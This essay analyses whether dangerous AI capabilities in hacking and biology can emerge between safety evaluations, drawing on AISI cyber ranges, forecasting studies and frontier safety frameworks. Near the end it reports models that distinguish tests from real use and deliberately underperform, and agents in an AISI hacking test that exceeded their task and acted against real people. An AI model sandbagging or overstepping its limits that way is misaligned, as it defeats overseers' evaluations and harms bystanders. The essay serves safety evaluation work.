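AISI's cyber ranges are simulated networks that a model must take over from start to finish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the first model to complete one, in April 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on a harder range in December. For biology, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. Here are the clearest changes in these tests, along with Moonshot's:

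| Test | Earlier result | Later result | Compared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network | Claude Opus 4.6 never finished and averaged 16 steps | Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps | Two models |
| Cooling Tower, a range with industrial equipment | Mythos Preview never finished | A newer checkpoint finished 3 of 10 attempts | Two versions of one model |
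| Zero Energy, a better-defended network | GPT-5.6 Sol never finished | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra finished every completed run | Successive models |
| Written instructions for biology experiments | Not feasible | First feasible ones in late 2024 | Successive models |
| Moonshot's hacking test | Predecessor scored 33% | Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81% | Two models |

Only Cooling Tower compares two versions of the same model, so it comes closest to showing a rapid gain during development, but the evidence is thin. The newer version had all three successes, but if the earlier version also made ten attempts, two equally capable versions would produce that split about one time in ten. On The Last Ones, the newer version finished 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, and luck would produce a gain at least that large about one time in five. Together the results make a real improvement likely, but they don't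 show how quickly it happened. The earlier version got stuck in the ordinary office part of Cooling Tower, so a modest gain in familiar skills could have let the newer version reach the rest.

AISI rightly concluded from the newer checkpoint that large gains don't always come with a new product, so anyone who tests only at launch would miss the gains that arrive between launches.

The Last Ones shows how partial scores can give warning. Full completions went from none to 3 in 10, while the average number of steps completed rose from 16 to 22. Recording only full network takeovers would have given no sign of progress before April, but counting steps would have shown that an earlier model was getting halfway through an attack that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours.

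The change on Zero Energy is the most striking, from no successes to success in every completed run. Neither figure shows how far GPT-5.6 Sol got, and the comparison skips all the versions between the two products. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The title describes the threat well, but the evidence doesn't establish that the models learned in a sudden step.

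Similar gains at two companies are also evidence that the improvement wasn't a lucky accident in one training run. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, soon after Mythos Preview had also completed it. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's conclusion that recent gains aren't limited to one family of models. Shared improvements in training methods would explain this better than two unrelated breakthroughs.

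In biology, the point at which a model seems to start giving feasible instructions depends partly on a cutoff. AISI graded instructions on a ten-point scale, where a score below 5 meant that an essential component was missing, so a steady rise from 4 to 6 would look like a new ability. Laboratory work later confirmed that some of the instructions were feasible, so the cutoff did mark a practical difference.

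The institute also found models that could do only parts of a task. They could retrieve the DNA sequences needed to design a plasmid, a circular piece of DNA used in genetic engineering, but often failed to join them in the right order. Such partial success is a warning, which the argument assumes we wouldn't get, but we can't tell from it how long models will take to learn the last part.

The comparison of the two Kimi models shows a large gain between widely spaced tests, but not how quickly it happened. At least one outside check took place between those tests. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out in July, three months before Kimi K3.1 Pro, and included a test of whether the model could turn a known vulnerability into a working attack.

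### What precursors can predict

Sceptics' best argument here is that even if averages hide jumps, the right measurements would reveal a capability before it becomes useful. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* draws this conclusion from work by Zhang and colleagues, who used simpler proxy tasks to predict performance on harder ones. It calls emergent abilities harder to predict than others but "not entirely unpredictable".

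If models always learned the parts of a task before the whole, testers could watch the parts for early warning. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* tested whether models learn in this order, using tasks built from simpler ones, such as changing "run" to "running" and then putting it in capitals. In 54 of 76 cases, models reached a fixed level of accuracy on the combined task no earlier than on its components. In 19 cases they reached it on the combined task before one of the components, and in three cases before both.

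The count of 54 overstates how much warning a tester would get, because "no earlier" includes ties. The checkpoints were about 20 billion tokens apart, so a model could learn a component and the combined task between the same two checkpoints and still count as following the expected order. A tester would then have seen both appear at once. The 22 exceptions also fit Minniti's finding that networks sometimes learn a common composite function directly.

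The same study predicted the learning curves of combined tasks from the curves of other tasks that produced similar activity inside the model. The predicted curves usually had about the right shape, but when the method could use only simple tasks, its predictions of accuracy were off by an average of 19 to 32 percentage points, depending on the model. The average error fell to between 7 and 20 points when the method could also use other combined tasks.

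A bigger obstacle to using this method for dangerous capabilities is that it can't forecast something no model has done. The researchers measured the internal activity for a task using only prompts that the model had answered correctly, and they predicted each point on a curve from the other tasks' scores at that same point in training. The method can therefore only fill in the history of something a model can already do.

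Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to forecast when an ability would appear. They took models that scored no better than chance on a task and trained them further on examples of it. This fine-tuning made the ability appear in weaker models than usual. They varied the number of examples, fitted a formula for how the point of emergence shifts with that number, and extrapolated to a model with no fine-tuning. On four standard benchmarks, they could in some cases use small models to predict accurately whether the ability would have appeared in models trained with up to four times as much computation.

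Bengio and colleagues put the recent growth in training computation at about fivefold a year. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes a little over ten months, which would give a developer enough time to prepare safeguards. But a company that trains its next model with ten times the computation would go beyond the range of the forecast. Snell and colleagues also worked with abilities that large models already had, so they could check their forecasts. For a new dangerous capability, someone would have to collect good examples of it and protect both those examples and the fine-tuned model.

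These studies weaken the claim that precursors give no signal, but they don't provide a dependable way to warn developers. A developer would more often be able to tell that a capability was getting closer than to predict when it would arrive.

### Looking for rare successes

The other way to get early notice is to look for the capability itself while it is still very unreliable. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts will almost certainly score zero on an ordinary test. If p is the chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance of seeing at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n:

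| True success rate | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 65% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |

AISI's trends report uses ten attempts per task unless otherwise noted, which is enough to follow a trend but not to rule out a capability. A model that succeeds on a quarter of its attempts will still fail all ten about 6% of the time, and that success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

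*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) proposes a method called PassUntil, which keeps sampling answers until a set number pass, sometimes only one or two. The success rate is roughly that number divided by the number of attempts. The method can reveal an improvement from one success in a million attempts to one in a thousand, when an ordinary test would record both rates as zero.

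An estimate based on a single success is very rough. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the first success has a 5% chance of coming before about attempt 500 and a 5% chance of coming after about attempt 30,000. For the second success, the same limits are about 3,600 and 47,000 attempts, which is a proportionally narrower range.

The method also needs a task that nobody can pass by guessing, which excludes multiple-choice exams, and the marking has to be extremely accurate. If a marking program wrongly passes 1 bad answer in 5,000 and the real success rate is 1 in 10,000, false successes will outnumber real ones two to one.

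How much warning the extra attempts give depends on how fast the success rate rises. If the odds of success doubled every month, they would take about ten months to rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, and a test of ten attempts would probably show no success until near the end of that period. If the odds doubled every week, the extra attempts would give about ten weeks of warning. If the model went from no chance to near certainty between two checkpoints, they would give none.

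### How far apart tests can be

Developers set out their testing plans in documents called frontier safety frameworks. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated one in 2025. The frameworks differ in the risks they cover, how they define dangerous levels of capability and what happens when a model reaches one. There is no established system for checking a developer's decision about acceptable risk before a release.

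A good plan combines a testing interval with a safety margin, so that the tests raise an alarm before the model is dangerous. Three leading companies first stated their intervals in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in method. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) called for tests after every fourfold increase, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2023) called for them after every twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) aimed for every sixfold increase. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned tests every three months to catch improvements made after the main training. All three companies have since revised these documents, and in 2024 Anthropic lengthened its three-month interval to six months.

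Intervals like these leave room for changes that are not sudden at all. Within one training run, computation grows in proportion to the number of steps, so a fourfold interval allows one test a quarter of the way through and the next at the end:

| Test after each | Largest share of training so far that can fall between tests |
| --- | --- |
| Twofold increase | 50% |
| Fourfold increase | 75% |
| Sixfold increase | 83% |

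If a model is tested only each time its training compute grows fourfold, a capability could rise slowly over the last 70% of a run, beginning after one test and finishing before the next. That rise would be quite gradual by the usual measure of abruptness. I think the most important weakness in the original argument about hidden jumps is that it focuses on whether learning is sudden, when a surprise requires only that the capability develop between two tests.

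The alarm level has to be far enough below the dangerous level that a model can't pass both between two tests. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic aimed to have the alarm go off at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. In the worst case, a model would pass the alarm level just after a test. By the next test, its effective compute would be four times the alarm level, and another 1.5-fold increase would make it dangerous. If effective compute grows fivefold a year, this leaves three months to respond, but a training run already under way could reach the dangerous level much faster.

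Such a margin works only if the capability tracks computation. A better prompt or harness can raise performance overnight with no further training. OpenAI nearly tripled a model's score on puzzle games by changing two settings. A margin stated in calendar time can also fail, because progress can speed up. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. An alarm set to give six months' warning at that rate would give only three and a half months at the 4.7-month doubling time the institute estimated in February, and the next two leading models exceeded even that trend.

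Developers can instead add safeguards while the danger is still uncertain. In 2025, several companies couldn't rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, so they released the models with additional safeguards rather than waiting for a test to prove the danger. This approach protects better against a sudden gain that tests miss than any particular testing interval does, but it also restricts some models that would have been harmless.

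Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, need larger margins because they can't recall a model after release. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on hacking tasks, so a dangerous ability will probably appear in a closed model first, giving these developers some advance notice.

### What better testing would add, and what it would cost

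Targeted tests can make rare successes much easier to find. Suppose an attack has four stages, and a model that reaches a stage has a 10% chance of completing it. It will complete the whole attack about once in 10,000 attempts. If testers start the model at each stage in turn, ten attempts per stage give a 65% chance of seeing a success at that stage. With forty attempts, testers could learn most of what would otherwise take thousands, and see which stage to watch. But connecting the stages may be harder for the model than completing them separately, or the model may find a route the testers never considered. Zero Energy reduces the second problem because its designers deliberately planted no route to success.

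Such tests require experts to build them and time people on them, and they soon become too easy for models. AISI had only six hacking tasks that take people eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The limit keeps results comparable across models, but it understates what an attacker with a larger budget could do. Testers therefore need one fixed test to follow the trend and another with generous limits to look for dangerous capabilities.

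Testing checkpoints more often would catch changes within a training run and show how long they took. A developer who tested each time the amount of training grew by 10% would need about 48 tests between 1% of the run and the end, compared with about four if it tested after each fourfold increase. Most of these checkpoints would be unfinished models that can't yet follow instructions or use tools well. Each would need some further training before the test, and with too little, the test could miss a capability that the finished model would have.

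The computing cost depends mainly on the number of attempts. AISI's ranges allow up to 100 million tokens per attempt. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, for one range:

| Testing plan | Attempts | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 attempts on one model | 10 | $1,000 |
| 10 attempts at each of 48 checkpoints | 480 | $48,000 |
| 10,000 attempts on one model | 10,000 | $1 million |
| 10,000 attempts at each of 48 checkpoints | 480,000 | $48 million |

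Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of a leading training run at about $500 million. Testing frequent checkpoints with a few attempts each would add almost nothing to that, while using thousands of attempts at each checkpoint would add about a tenth for each range. A sensible developer would test often with a few attempts and save the large samples for stages where partial scores had started to change.

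More tests won't help if a model deliberately underperforms on them. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that some have deliberately underperformed in experiments. AISI found that models could sometimes underperform when told to, but by late 2025 there was no evidence of models doing so spontaneously. Fine-tuning on the task may recover some hidden ability, which gives testers another reason to use Snell's method even if its forecasts are imprecise.

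Testing for dangerous capabilities also creates danger. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a hacking test in which AI agents with internet access went beyond their assigned task and took sustained action against real people. AISI reported the incident in August 2026, paused its highest-risk hacking tests, and tightened its monitoring and its controls on internet access. It resumed most testing only around 1 October. By then, GPT-6 Astra, which later solved Zero Energy, had been setting records on other benchmarks for weeks.
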